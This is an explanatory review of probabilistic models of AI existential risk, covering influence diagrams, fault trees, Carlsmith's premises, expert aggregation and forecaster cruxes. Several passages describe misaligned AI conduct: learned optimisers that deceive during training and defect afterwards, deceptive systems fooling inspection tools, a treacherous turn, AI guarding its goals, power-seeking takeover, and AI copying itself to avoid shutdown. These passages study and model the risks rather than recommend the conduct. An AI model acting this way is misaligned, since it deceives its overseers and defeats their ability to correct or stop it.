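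| Will many systems have comparable power? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table shows that Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less than the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff might suggest. Both expect an explosion, though Christiano expects rapid but continuous growth first, which would give people more warning and make it harder for one project to get far ahead.

The model gives two routes to an explosion. In the first, AI improves its own software. This requires that improvements do not become exponentially harder, that there is no ceiling just above human intelligence, and that slow physical processes do not hold the research back. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks the last condition would not be met, because even very intelligent systems would have to wait for feedback from the world. In the second, AI improves hardware, so people can run more copies of the AI, and those copies improve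 hardware further. Their combined abilities could explode even if no individual copy became more intelligent.

A jump without self-improvement could come from a "missing gear", a final component without which the rest hardly works. An almost complete brain emulation, for example, might be nearly useless. It could also come from spare hardware, if developers could immediately make thousands of copies of the first HLMI or run it very fast.

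Without a missing gear, a jump in the software depends on how many breakthroughs remain, since the model assumes that they are all about the same size. Martin and Eth gave provisional ranges:

- *Few:* up to two new paradigms (approaches as broad as deep learning) and up to nine smaller breakthroughs.
- *Intermediate:* three to nine paradigms and 10 to 100 smaller breakthroughs.
- *Huge:* more than that.

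The project's researchers had not decided what counts as a fundamental breakthrough. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who listed four breakthroughs still needed for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and note that each of his might contain several of theirs. Until someone settles the definition, an expert's answer of "four" could fall into two different categories.

If there is no intelligence explosion, the model estimates growth from the changes that followed the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. That comparison alone suggests the economy would double in days to weeks, which is faster than Hanson's position in the table. The model then adjusts this figure for how hard AI is to improve. A sceptic who expects doublings to take years must therefore do more than reject an intelligence explosion. They must also rely on a very large adjustment or reject the comparison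 with earlier revolutions.

### Learned optimisation, safety research and failure

In Cottier's post *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization*, a developer trains a program to find the shortest way out of a maze. Every door in the training mazes is red, including the exit. The program may learn to search efficiently for red doors. It would then do well in training but go to the wrong place when the exit is blue. It still searches well, but its objective is not the one the developer wanted. "Inner alignment" is the problem of making the program's objective match the developer's.

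The module counts an inner alignment failure if all four of these are true:

1. HLMI contains a learned optimiser, a part that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own.
2. That objective matches the intended one in training but not in other circumstances.
3. The mismatch is dangerous enough that people cannot rely on correcting the system.
4. People fail to stop its deployment.

Each step has its own inputs. Brain emulation might avoid the first step, because nobody trains the emulation from scratch. A system trained on a very general task may be more likely to contain an optimiser than one trained on maths word problems. The second step has little structure because the team found little debate about it. There seem to be many more ways to do well in training than to share the intended objective.

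Most of the detail concerns the third step. Cottier compares a deceptive system to an employee who works hard during a trial period, then does the minimum once he has a permanent job. A second employee wants to do whatever the company wants and learns what that is from successful colleagues. Both do well during the trial, so an employer can't tell them apart by their performance. One argument for expecting deception is that an AI with almost any objective could have a reason to deceive, whereas a helpful one has to aim at its developers' objective. But deception also requires the system to care about what happens after training and to understand the training process, which may make it harder to learn.

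This module represents the effect of safety research as "reduction factors" that divide a probability. If better tools for inspecting a system cut the chance of missing the danger from 0.4 to 0.2, the factor is 2. Cottier allows for factors below 1, because a deceptive system might exploit flaws in the tools and make its overseers overconfident. A factor of 0.8 would raise the chance from 0.4 to 0.5. Users can therefore enter the possibility that the research does harm, which few arguments about research funding consider.

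The module mostly follows *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper that also appeared as a series of forum posts. Cottier considered responses and other perspectives on it but did not model them explicitly. Someone who thinks "optimiser" is a poor description of trained AI can give the first step a low probability but cannot enter a different account of how training goes wrong.

The wider model includes two ways to prevent misaligned HLMI. Developers could align it in advance, which requires inner alignment, outer alignment (giving the system an objective that captures what people want) and perhaps more basic research. Or they could build a system that accepts correction, then fix problems as they appear. The module on safety research covers whether different research agendas would help with either approach.

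*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* describes two failures as the model's main outputs, which people would examine to guide their decisions. In one, a single high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world and causes an existential catastrophe. In the other, people lose control gradually, and no one system or group has to take over. The model represents these scenarios separately, whereas a single root claim about AI catastrophe would combine them.

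### What the software could calculate

The team built the model in Analytica, a commercial program for influence diagrams. Once a user enters a range of possible values for each uncertain quantity, the program can run a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value from each range, calculates the outcome, and repeats this many times. If 300 of 1,000 runs produce a catastrophe, the estimated probability is 0.3. A user can then change one assumption and run the simulation again.

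The model's structure was ready before its numbers were. The budget rules, the ranges for breakthroughs and the yearly rates from past projects were working assumptions or illustrations. For undiscovered methods, the team divided the six known routes by the 65 years since 1956 to get a 9% yearly chance that someone would invent a new one, an approach it called naive. A funder could not have learned much about the actual risk from a precise result based on such inputs.

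Few readers could examine the model directly. According to Analytica's *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, the software's free edition can run models of any size but cannot create more than 100 variables or other objects. Editing the full model therefore required a paid licence. Englander's team had built a dashboard where users could enter their own numbers, but left it out of the posts because they focused on the map. The online version of the software was clunky and unreliable at the time. One reader found no legible copy of the full diagram in the posts or the report and asked for one. The team later told another reader that the model was available privately.

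### Manheim and Durland on what links should mean

Harrison Durland had been looking for something closer to an argument map. In a forum post he proposed an "epistemic map" that would connect claims, studies, datasets and authors, with every link labeled to show, for example, that one claim supports another, that two claims are inconsistent, or that a study relied on a particular dataset. He had tried this on research about poverty and terrorism, using an old version of the program Semantica Pro.

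Members of the MTAIR team told him about their project. Durland said that it was one of the closest things he had seen, but that its links seemed to say little more than "X influences Y". Manheim liked the idea of richer links. However, he thought that much of the debate concerned predictions, and he gave an example that looks like this as a map:

```
1. Comparisons with the brain suggest that we already have
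   enough computing power for AI.
   |
   |-- AGAINST 1: Training an AI is more like evolving a brain
       than running one.
         |
         |-- PREDICTION: Enough computing is 30 years away.
               |
               |-- AGAINST: Aiming directly at our goal is more
                   efficient than evolution.
                     |
                     |-- AGAINST: We do not know exactly what
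                     |   we are aiming for.
                     |
                     |-- FOR: We still manage things like
                         computer vision.
```

Manheim wanted to know how strong these arguments were and how they changed the expected date of AI. Semantica Pro could not calculate an argument's effect on the speed of progress, such as a 50% increase, give or take 5%. Analytica could, but Manheim acknowledged that it "doesn't really do the other half of representing conflicting models".

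The paths module shows what each approach leaves out. The first two arguments correspond roughly to the module's lifetime and evolution anchors, and the claim about efficiency to the speed-up engineers might achieve. The model can use all three to estimate a date. But, like other influence diagrams, it would not show the reply that we do not know what we are aiming for. Durland's map would include that reply without estimating how many years it adds.

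Durland agreed that his software needed calculation or at least logical rules. If someone found a flaw in a study, he wanted the software to flag every claim that depended on it. He had found an experiment on prediction markets that he considered badly designed. Perhaps 50 to 100 later studies had cited it, and some had based their own designs on it. Manheim suggested representing different parts of the debate in different ways and offered to collaborate. He defended choosing an imperfect tool, saying the team could otherwise spend all the time until superintelligence "debating preliminaries".

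### Comments and elicitation

The team wanted criticism, and *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021) described readers' feedback on the posts as a form of expert elicitation. The forum's index shows 11 comments on the analogies post, 8 on paths to HLMI, 6 on safety research, one on takeoff and none on the other four, including the post on failure modes.

Some comments exposed problems with the model. One node was for the question of whether machine learning shows that intelligence is easy to improve. A commenter pointed out that this might refer to the systems of 2021 or to whatever produces HLMI. He suspected that existing systems were a dead end and that a major insight was still missing, but he also thought that progress could be very fast once someone found it. If he answered "no" about existing systems, the model would count this as evidence against the fast takeoff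 he expected. A team member replied that later posts would distinguish the different ways a jump could happen. Even so, two experts with opposite views could give the same answer for that node.

Another commenter proposed recording human brain activity and training a neural network to imitate it. This approach belongs partly to deep learning and partly to brain emulation. The respondent called it "a cop-out" to file the idea under other methods and admitted that the model handled intermediate approaches badly. One reader thought the series deserved more attention but was long, dense and mostly a summary of existing arguments. He suggested that funders pay for an interactive website.

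This confusion over terms was also why the team did not start by asking experts for probabilities. Researchers would normally ask experts to check a model's structure, collect probabilities for each node and perhaps average them. That would fail if the experts understood the questions differently. For instance, two researchers asked whether learned optimisers will emerge might have different systems in mind. People who had never worried about the problem might not be able to answer at all, so the results would mostly reflect the views of those who had.

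Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble therefore began with pile sorting, a method from anthropology and sociology. A participant receives cards with terms from AI safety and sorts them into groups, adding or copying cards where necessary. The interviewer asks why some terms belong together and whether other people would agree. If one expert puts "deception" with security problems and another puts it with flaws in training, that difference may explain why they later give different probabilities.

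The team had tested the procedure only on its own members and had found no good way to summarise the results other than describing each conversation at length. Choosing experts was also difficult. A question about the neocortex needs different people from one about AI deception, and someone who understands a subject well may still be bad at forecasting. The team considered combining specialists with general forecasters.

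The team also planned to include "meta-uncertainties" that would reduce confidence in every result, such as the unreliability of long-term forecasts and the chance that the model itself was wrong. The team acknowledged that the map might be more valuable than any numbers, and that they might not learn much even from the pile sorting.

The 2022 report still described the software version as "initial". Analytica reports that Englander continued trying to quantify parts of the model with Lonnie Chrisman and Max Henrion, who help run the company behind the software. A numerical model appeared under the project's name in 2023. Martin moved into research on AI governance. A later thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, adopted the project's method and tried to automate much of it with language models.

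## Models that put probabilities on the steps to catastrophe

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project produced a large argument map but had few numbers to put in it. Other researchers instead listed a few steps that would together lead to catastrophe, estimated the probability of each and multiplied the estimates.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into the events that could cause it. Events are joined by an AND gate if all of them must occur to cause the failure, or by an OR gate if any one is enough. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, the method comes from the nuclear industry, where engineers start from a system's failure and work back to its causes.

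Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. The story begins with a "seed AI" that improves its own hardware or software and so produces ever more intelligent successors. It ends when one of them has enough power to dominate the world and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. The upper part of the tree, with one branch filled in, looks like this:

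```
SUPERINTELLIGENCE CATASTROPHE
 |
AND
 |-- The AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
 |     |
 |    AND
 |     |-- 1. Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence.
 |     |-- 2. People create a seed AI.
 |     |        |
 |     |       OR
 |     |        |-- a new design
 |     |        |-- whole brain emulation
 |     |        |     (AND: scan, translate, simulate)
 |     |        |-- some other kind
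 |     |-- 3. Containment fails.
 |
 |-- The AI acts unsafely.
       |
      AND
       |-- 4. People fail to make its goals safe.
       |-- 5. It does not make its own goals safe.
       |-- 6. Nothing deters it.
```

If any of the six numbered conditions is false, this catastrophe does not happen. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, but made-up ones show how the gates would work. Suppose the chance of scanning a brain in enough detail is 0.5, the chance of translating the scan into digital form is 0.5 given the scan, and the chance of running the result is 0.4 given both. The AND gate multiplies these to give 0.1 for whole brain emulation. If there is also an independent 0.3 chance that people create a seed AI of a new design, the OR gate gives a chance of 1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 0.37 that at least one of the two succeeds. This calculation leaves out the branch for other kinds of seed AI.

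Borrowing from influence diagrams, Barrett and Baum also added five interventions, with arrows from each to the events it might affect. For example, technology that enhanced people's abilities could help them keep up with an AI that improves slowly, so its arrow leads to slow rather than fast self-improvement.

Safe goals were harder to model because researchers disagreed about what would make an AI's goals safe. One version of this branch has three approaches (mathematical proof, training during self-improvement, and anything else), each of which could fail in five ways and in either of two periods. Each of the 30 resulting endpoints would need its own estimate.

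In another version, Barrett and Baum could not decide which gate to draw, so they labelled it "AND/OR?". It combines the failures of four safeguards: safe goals, stable goals, openness to training, and other measures. The gate should be AND if any one safeguard is enough to keep the AI safe, since all four would then have to fail, and OR if the AI needs all four, since a single failure would then make it unsafe. If each safeguard has an independent 0.5 chance of failure, the probability that the AI is unsafe is 0.06 with AND and 0.94 with OR, a bigger difference than any plausible refinement of the individual estimates would make.

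Their account of containment is inconsistent about the same choice. They write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, then restate this with *and*. Their definition requires *and*, since either safeguard alone would keep the AI from gaining a decisive advantage.

### Locating a disagreement on the tree

A year later, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) used the tree to compare the views of Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticised Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The paper matched three disputes between them to three of the six conditions in the tree.

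- *Containment.* Bostrom warns of a treacherous turn after a period of pretended good behaviour. Goertzel replies that keeping up a web of lies is difficult, so an AI of middling intelligence would reveal its bad values before it learned to hide them. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble".
- *Goals that people give the AI.* Bostrom argues that it is easier to build an AI that wants to count grains of sand than one with human values. Goertzel thinks that human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but not extraordinarily hard.
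- *Goals that the AI gives itself.* Bostrom expects an AI to protect its present goals, because a future self with different goals would not pursue them. Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on universal values, though he concedes that these could permit things people would find abhorrent.

Baum and colleagues then chose the numbers themselves, trying to be faithful to each man's arguments:

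| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People fail to make the AI's goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the probabilities of the other three conditions are set to 1, Bostrom's column gives 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.51 and Goertzel's gives 0.1. The last column shows the weight that Baum and colleagues put on Bostrom's view of each question, and the remaining weight goes to Goertzel's. Averaging each row with those weights and multiplying the results gives 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 = 0.25.

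Replacing Goertzel's figure with Bostrom's multiplies the result by 1.2 for containment, 2.25 for the goals people give the AI, and 1.9 for the goals it gives itself. On these numbers, the treacherous turn matters least, because the modellers let it move the containment estimate by only 0.1. They reasoned that deception is one of several ways for containment to fail.

The tree can also be applied to a practical dispute. Bostrom has proposed isolating the scientists on a superintelligence project from the outside world, while Goertzel thinks an AI that interacts with many people is less likely to go wrong. Isolation could make containment more reliable but give the AI fewer chances to learn human values. If it lowered the first weighted probability from 0.51 to 0.4, it would reduce the overall risk only if the second, currently 0.55, stayed below about 0.7.

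Baum and colleagues warn that their estimates could be off by several orders of magnitude and that both experts could be wrong. They also admit that they had no justification for setting the probabilities of the other conditions to 1, especially the condition that people create a seed AI. They think the details of the analysis are more valuable than its results. This seems right, because a reader can learn from the trade-off over isolation without accepting the 0.25 figure.

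### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* relies less on self-improvement and does not require one AI to dominate the world. It concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. In April 2021 Carlsmith gave these probabilities, each conditional on the premises above it:

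| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
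| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises reduce the total most. On the third, Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would behave well in every situation. But a system needs to behave well only in the situations it actually meets, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less serious than losing control of the world.

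The fourth premise gets a higher probability because it assumes the earlier ones are true. If dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones and developers have strong incentives to build them, some careless developer will probably deploy one. The main reason given for doubt is that earlier, smaller accidents might already have led people to act.

Barrett and Baum assume, for the sake of analysis, that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself. Carlsmith assigns a 95% probability to the premise that it would be a catastrophe if people lost power permanently and unintentionally. He allows that sharing power with AI might one day be the right choice, but wants people to make that choice knowingly.

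Carlsmith called his 5% estimate highly unstable. His best guess varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the results ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The note gives no new probabilities for the six premises, so readers cannot tell which ones he revised. Raising the third premise's probability from 40% to 78% would bring the overall probability to 10%, and would mean that he had become much more worried about alignment. Raising each of the second to fifth probabilities by a little under a fifth of its value would have the same effect, but would mean that he had become slightly more worried about almost everything.

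### Combining experts

Someone who combines several experts' probabilities has to decide whether to average them before or after multiplying. Baum and colleagues also tried giving Bostrom and Goertzel equal weight. They averaged the two experts' probabilities for each condition and then multiplied the averages, which gave 0.26. Multiplying each expert's probabilities first and then averaging the two results would have given 0.31.

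The difference can be far larger with six steps. Suppose that one expert gives every step a probability of 0.9 and another gives every step 0.3:

| | Each step | All six steps |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.9 | 0.9⁶ = 0.53 |
| Second expert | 0.3 | 0.3⁶ = 0.0007 |
| Average of the two results | | 0.27 |
| Average at each step, then multiply | 0.6 | 0.6⁶ = 0.05 |

Averaging the final results is like tossing one coin to decide which expert is right about everything. Averaging at each step is like tossing a new coin for each of the six steps, so the first expert might be right about incentives and the second about alignment. The product of the six probabilities is then high only if the first expert wins nearly every toss, and it exceeds 0.1 in only 7 of the 64 possible sequences.

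Tossing one coin for all six steps makes more sense if each expert's answers come from a single underlying belief, while tossing a separate coin for each step makes more sense if the steps depend on unrelated matters. As an example of the first case, someone who thinks that intelligent agents are very hard to control will probably give high probabilities for both the fourth and fifth of Carlsmith's premises, and evidence that supports one will tend to support the other. Most sets of experts probably fall between these cases, which a modeller could represent by making the answers partly correlated.

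Averaging final results also has a weakness, because the highest estimate largely determines the average. If the second expert lowered the probability of every step from 0.3 to 0.1, the average would still be 0.27.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Bates argued that the spread of expert opinion matters at least as much as its average. Bates posted the essay under the pseudonym Froolow and entered it in an AI risk contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund.

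The inputs came from a survey of 42 people in online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates adapted Carlsmith's steps to the contest's question, which assumed that people would build artificial general intelligence and set no 2070 deadline for the catastrophe. Taken at face value, the answers implied a risk between 10% and 50%.

Bates used a program that drew a value for each step from the range of opinion, rather than using the average answer. The program multiplied these values and repeated the process many times. This gave a best estimate of 1.6% for the risk from out-of-control AI, and more than half of the simulated results were below 3%. The essay concludes that people probably live in a low-risk world.

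A smaller example shows why the results cluster near zero. Suppose there are two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. The four equally likely combinations have products of 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. Three of the four are below 0.1, because one low value is enough to make the product low. The risk is therefore "probably" under 10%, but the mean is 0.25, the same as the product of the average probabilities (0.5 × 0.5).

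Anyone who has to act before learning which combination is real should use the mean. An insurer covering four houses with those chances of fire should expect one fire, even though three of the houses are fairly safe. Bates's 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives much less weight to the highest results and comes to about 0.13 for the four products above. There are reasonable arguments for using it to combine several forecasters' answers to the same question, but averaging over the worlds people might live in is a different task.

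The essay's practical advice still holds despite this objection, because if the risk could be either very low or very high, it is valuable to find out which. Bates suggests studying whether people could stop a misbehaving AI that had already gained substantial resources. The self-described experts put the chance that people would fail at about three in four, and the other respondents put it at about one in two. This gap accounted for almost all the difference between the groups' overall estimates. Bates also does not treat 1.6% as negligible, and compares it to a risk of death that a bone marrow donor might hesitate to accept.

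### The 2023 model

Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander produced the first numerical estimates under the name of the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project. Their 2023 article, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, came with an online version of Carlsmith's calculation in which readers could enter their own estimates with sliders.

The model also contains estimates by experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report at the request of Open Philanthropy, his employer. Their estimates differed widely. According to the article, one AI expert may answer 15% where another answers 80%, a gap that is rare between two meteorologists forecasting rain. A few reviewers did not accept how Carlsmith divided the problem, so the model has no result for them.

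To represent this disagreement, the model replaces each probability with a range. It converts a probability *p* into a logit, the logarithm of its odds:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Unlike probabilities, logits have no upper or lower limit, so the modellers could fit a bell curve to them. They centred each curve on the reviewers' median and matched its width to the reviewers' disagreement. The program then draws six values, converts them back into probabilities and multiplies them. The result expresses second-order uncertainty (uncertainty about which probability is right).

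The reviewers' median for existential catastrophe was 9.15%. When the program drew from the six curves, however, half of its results were below 1% and about a tenth were above 15%. The article takes this to mean that an expert has a 50% chance of putting the risk below 1%, which is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' median. The program draws each step independently, as in the six-coin example, so many of its simulated experts hold a mixture of views that no reviewer held, such as one reviewer's optimism about alignment combined with another's optimism about deployment.

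Martin, Chrisman and Englander did answer Bates's main claim. Starting from Carlsmith's own probabilities, they gradually widened the uncertainty around each one. The median result fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moved. For any two uncertain quantities,

E[*xy*] = E[*x*] E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*),

where E means the average and the covariance, cov, is positive if the two tend to be high together. If they are independent, the covariance is zero and extra uncertainty leaves the average product unchanged. The drop in the median is therefore no reason to think that the world is safer.

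They add that the effect reverses, without any change in AI itself, if the model requires several steps for survival instead of for catastrophe. Suppose that people must both solve alignment and persuade every developer to use the solution, and that each step's probability of success is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The median chance of survival is then 0.09, so the median risk of catastrophe is 0.91.

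Bates had borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have detected no alien civilisations in such a large galaxy. The spread changes the answer there because the question was how likely it is that the galaxy has no other detectable civilisation, and a wide spread makes very low numbers of civilisations more likely. In Carlsmith's calculation the uncertain quantity is already a probability, so its mean is the answer.

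The reply to Bates is correct if the covariance is zero, but the article says it probably isn't, and the model has no way to include it. In the example with two experts, leaving out the covariance reduces the mean from 0.27 to 0.05. The 2023 model avoids the mistake of relying on the median, but it may still understate the average risk that its reviewers' opinions imply.

Unlike the earlier calculations, it also lets readers give weight to "outside views", which compare the case for AI catastrophe with broader classes of prediction. One such view is that past predictions of disaster have often been wrong, perhaps because forecasters underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a danger they can see coming. Another compares AI with a new and more intelligent species, which suggests danger. Participants at a later workshop recommended giving outside views as much weight as Carlsmith's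 steps, which was more than the model gave them by default. Choosing the weights adds another guess to the calculation, but people already make that guess implicitly whenever they distrust a detailed argument.

### Objections to the products

Extra premises can push an estimate down, a problem Yudkowsky named the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith tested his answers by reducing the six premises to three: the systems are feasible (65%), alignment is much harder than building something dangerous but attractive (35%), and the dangerous systems cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%. He also rephrased the premises as ways for things to go well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe.

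The close match is weak evidence, because Carlsmith tried to keep his answers consistent and says he had grown used to thinking in six steps. A better test would be to give the short list to one group and the long list to another. Bias in one method also does not make an unaided guess more accurate, and Carlsmith points out that a short list can mislead in the opposite direction. "Misaligned AI takes over" sounds like one event, but somebody has to deploy the system, and everyone has to fail to stop it.

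Conditional probabilities allow for steps that depend on one another, but they are hard to estimate. Participants in the workshop on the 2023 model noticed that Carlsmith's third premise could be true in very different scenarios. In one, cautious companies have aligned AI and use it for defence while a reckless competitor deploys something dangerous. In another, every system is misaligned but progress is slow. In a third, a misaligned AI improves so quickly that nobody has time to respond. Anyone giving a single probability for the fourth premise has to average over all of these scenarios, weighted by how likely each one is. Few people could do that in their heads, and splitting the premise into separate scenarios would bring back the complexity that a short list of premises was meant to avoid.

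Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also leaves out any route to catastrophe that skips one. Carlsmith mentions several, such as people building the systems out of scientific curiosity without strong incentives, or AI that lacks one of his three properties seeking power anyway. He would add one or two percentage points for such cases. The workshop participants suggested that an AI might also gain power legally or through quiet manipulation, causing little damage until people had lost control. The fourth premise, which requires $1 trillion of damage, would then be false even though the takeover succeeded. They also described catastrophes that Carlsmith deliberately excluded, in which rapid technological and social change goes badly wrong without any AI seeking power.

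Barrett and Baum dealt with missing routes by adding branches for "other" kinds of seed AI and "other" failures. This makes the diagram nominally complete, but whoever fills it in must estimate the probability of something nobody has described.

The last objection is that a figure such as 5.1% makes guesses look like measurements. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) says there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe, so experts often give their best guesses as probabilities. He argues that policymakers can also use other tools for handling uncertainty. Carlsmith published numbers to make disagreement more productive, which is a fair reason for a single writer explaining what he thinks. It is less convincing when somebody else fits curves to a group's guesses and runs thousands of simulations, because the extra math describes the disagreement more precisely without adding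 any evidence about AI.

Martin, Chrisman and Englander reply with an example from another field. For decades, environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies disagreed about what to do with the oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. A model moved the discussion to specific assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations then supported the same plan, which became state law. This is good evidence that a model can help people who disagree. But the organisations were choosing among options for platforms that already existed. People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about what the systems will be like, and no one can inspect them yet.

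### Newer pathway models

Some recent work keeps the step-by-step structure and drops the multiplication. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, covers six dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- sudden loss of control
- gradual loss of control
- environmental risk
- geopolitical risk

Each has a flowchart that runs from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of an agent such as a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin says the aim is to map pathways, not to quantify the risks.

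Chin's work covers much more than the earlier models, which concerned AI that escapes human control. It includes deliberate misuse, which the 2019 diagram of alignment hypotheses left out. Chin also describes every danger along seven dimensions, including whether someone intends the harm, whether it comes from one AI or several interacting, and whether its causes are linear.

Fault trees and products of probabilities both handle nonlinear risks poorly. Small faults in a tightly connected system can set off feedback loops, so that a minor disruption brings down a whole supply chain, for example, even though every part was working as designed. A list of steps that must each succeed or fail does not represent this well. Chin's flowcharts do not calculate the effects of feedback either, but risk managers can use the classification of risks by linearity to see when they need a different method.

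The newer work draws rather little on the older. Chin's literature review mentions a model of major pathways to superintelligence catastrophe, evidently Barrett and Baum's, but for its recommendation that the subject be a research priority. The six flowcharts follow the practice of AI companies and regulators instead of extending that model's tree. These organisations now often assess dangerous abilities one at a time, and their "risk modelling" need not involve numbers.

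A pathway without numbers can still show where to intervene. In the weapons example, an AI company could check who its customers are or make its model harder to steal. But the flowchart cannot show which of these would prevent more attacks for the same cost. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds more generally that analyses of AI catastrophe are difficult to use directly for ranking safety measures, setting limits on acceptable risk or comparing policies.

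## Forecasters asked which questions would change their minds

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy used a fault tree to compare Bostrom's views with Goertzel's, but they had to guess both men's probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked people on each side of the debate for their own probabilities and for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change those probabilities.

In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster (a generalist with an outstanding forecasting record) put it at 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not absorbed the arguments for AI risk, while others thought the experts spent too little time with thoughtful sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024)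 describes a second attempt in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much more discussion. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025 as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

### Eight weeks of discussion

The institute recruited eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. The sceptics had each given extinction from AI a probability below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give more than 10%. To find the concerned participants, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

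The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Carlsmith's definition was broader because he counted a permanent loss of power to AI even if most people survived.

The project had four main parts:

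1. The sceptics read essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists.
2. Participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks each of them also had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.
3. These discussions produced about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions, on which participants spent about ten minutes each, and four on which they spent about an hour.
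4. For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and their probability of existential catastrophe if it was. The organisers worked out the probability for a "no" from these answers.

The two groups ended almost as far apart as they began:

| Probability of existential catastrophe | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
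| Mean before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% owed little to the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said governments and the public had taken AI more seriously than they expected. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began. Another participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to scenarios in which people survive an AI takeover.

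At the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against the groups having misunderstood each other in their summary, and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" fits better, because people can summarise an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. The size of the gap between the groups also reflects how the institute chose the participants, so it does not show how far apart experts and forecasters are in general.

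### The best short-run cruxes

The study measures a crux by both how likely an answer is and how much it would change someone's mind. For example, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. But the sceptics thought there was only about a 0.2% chance of this happening, so they did not expect to learn much from the question.

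The table gives the median answers to some of the strongest questions. Each figure is a separate median, so a row may not match any one person's beliefs.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
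| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster's risk estimate reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
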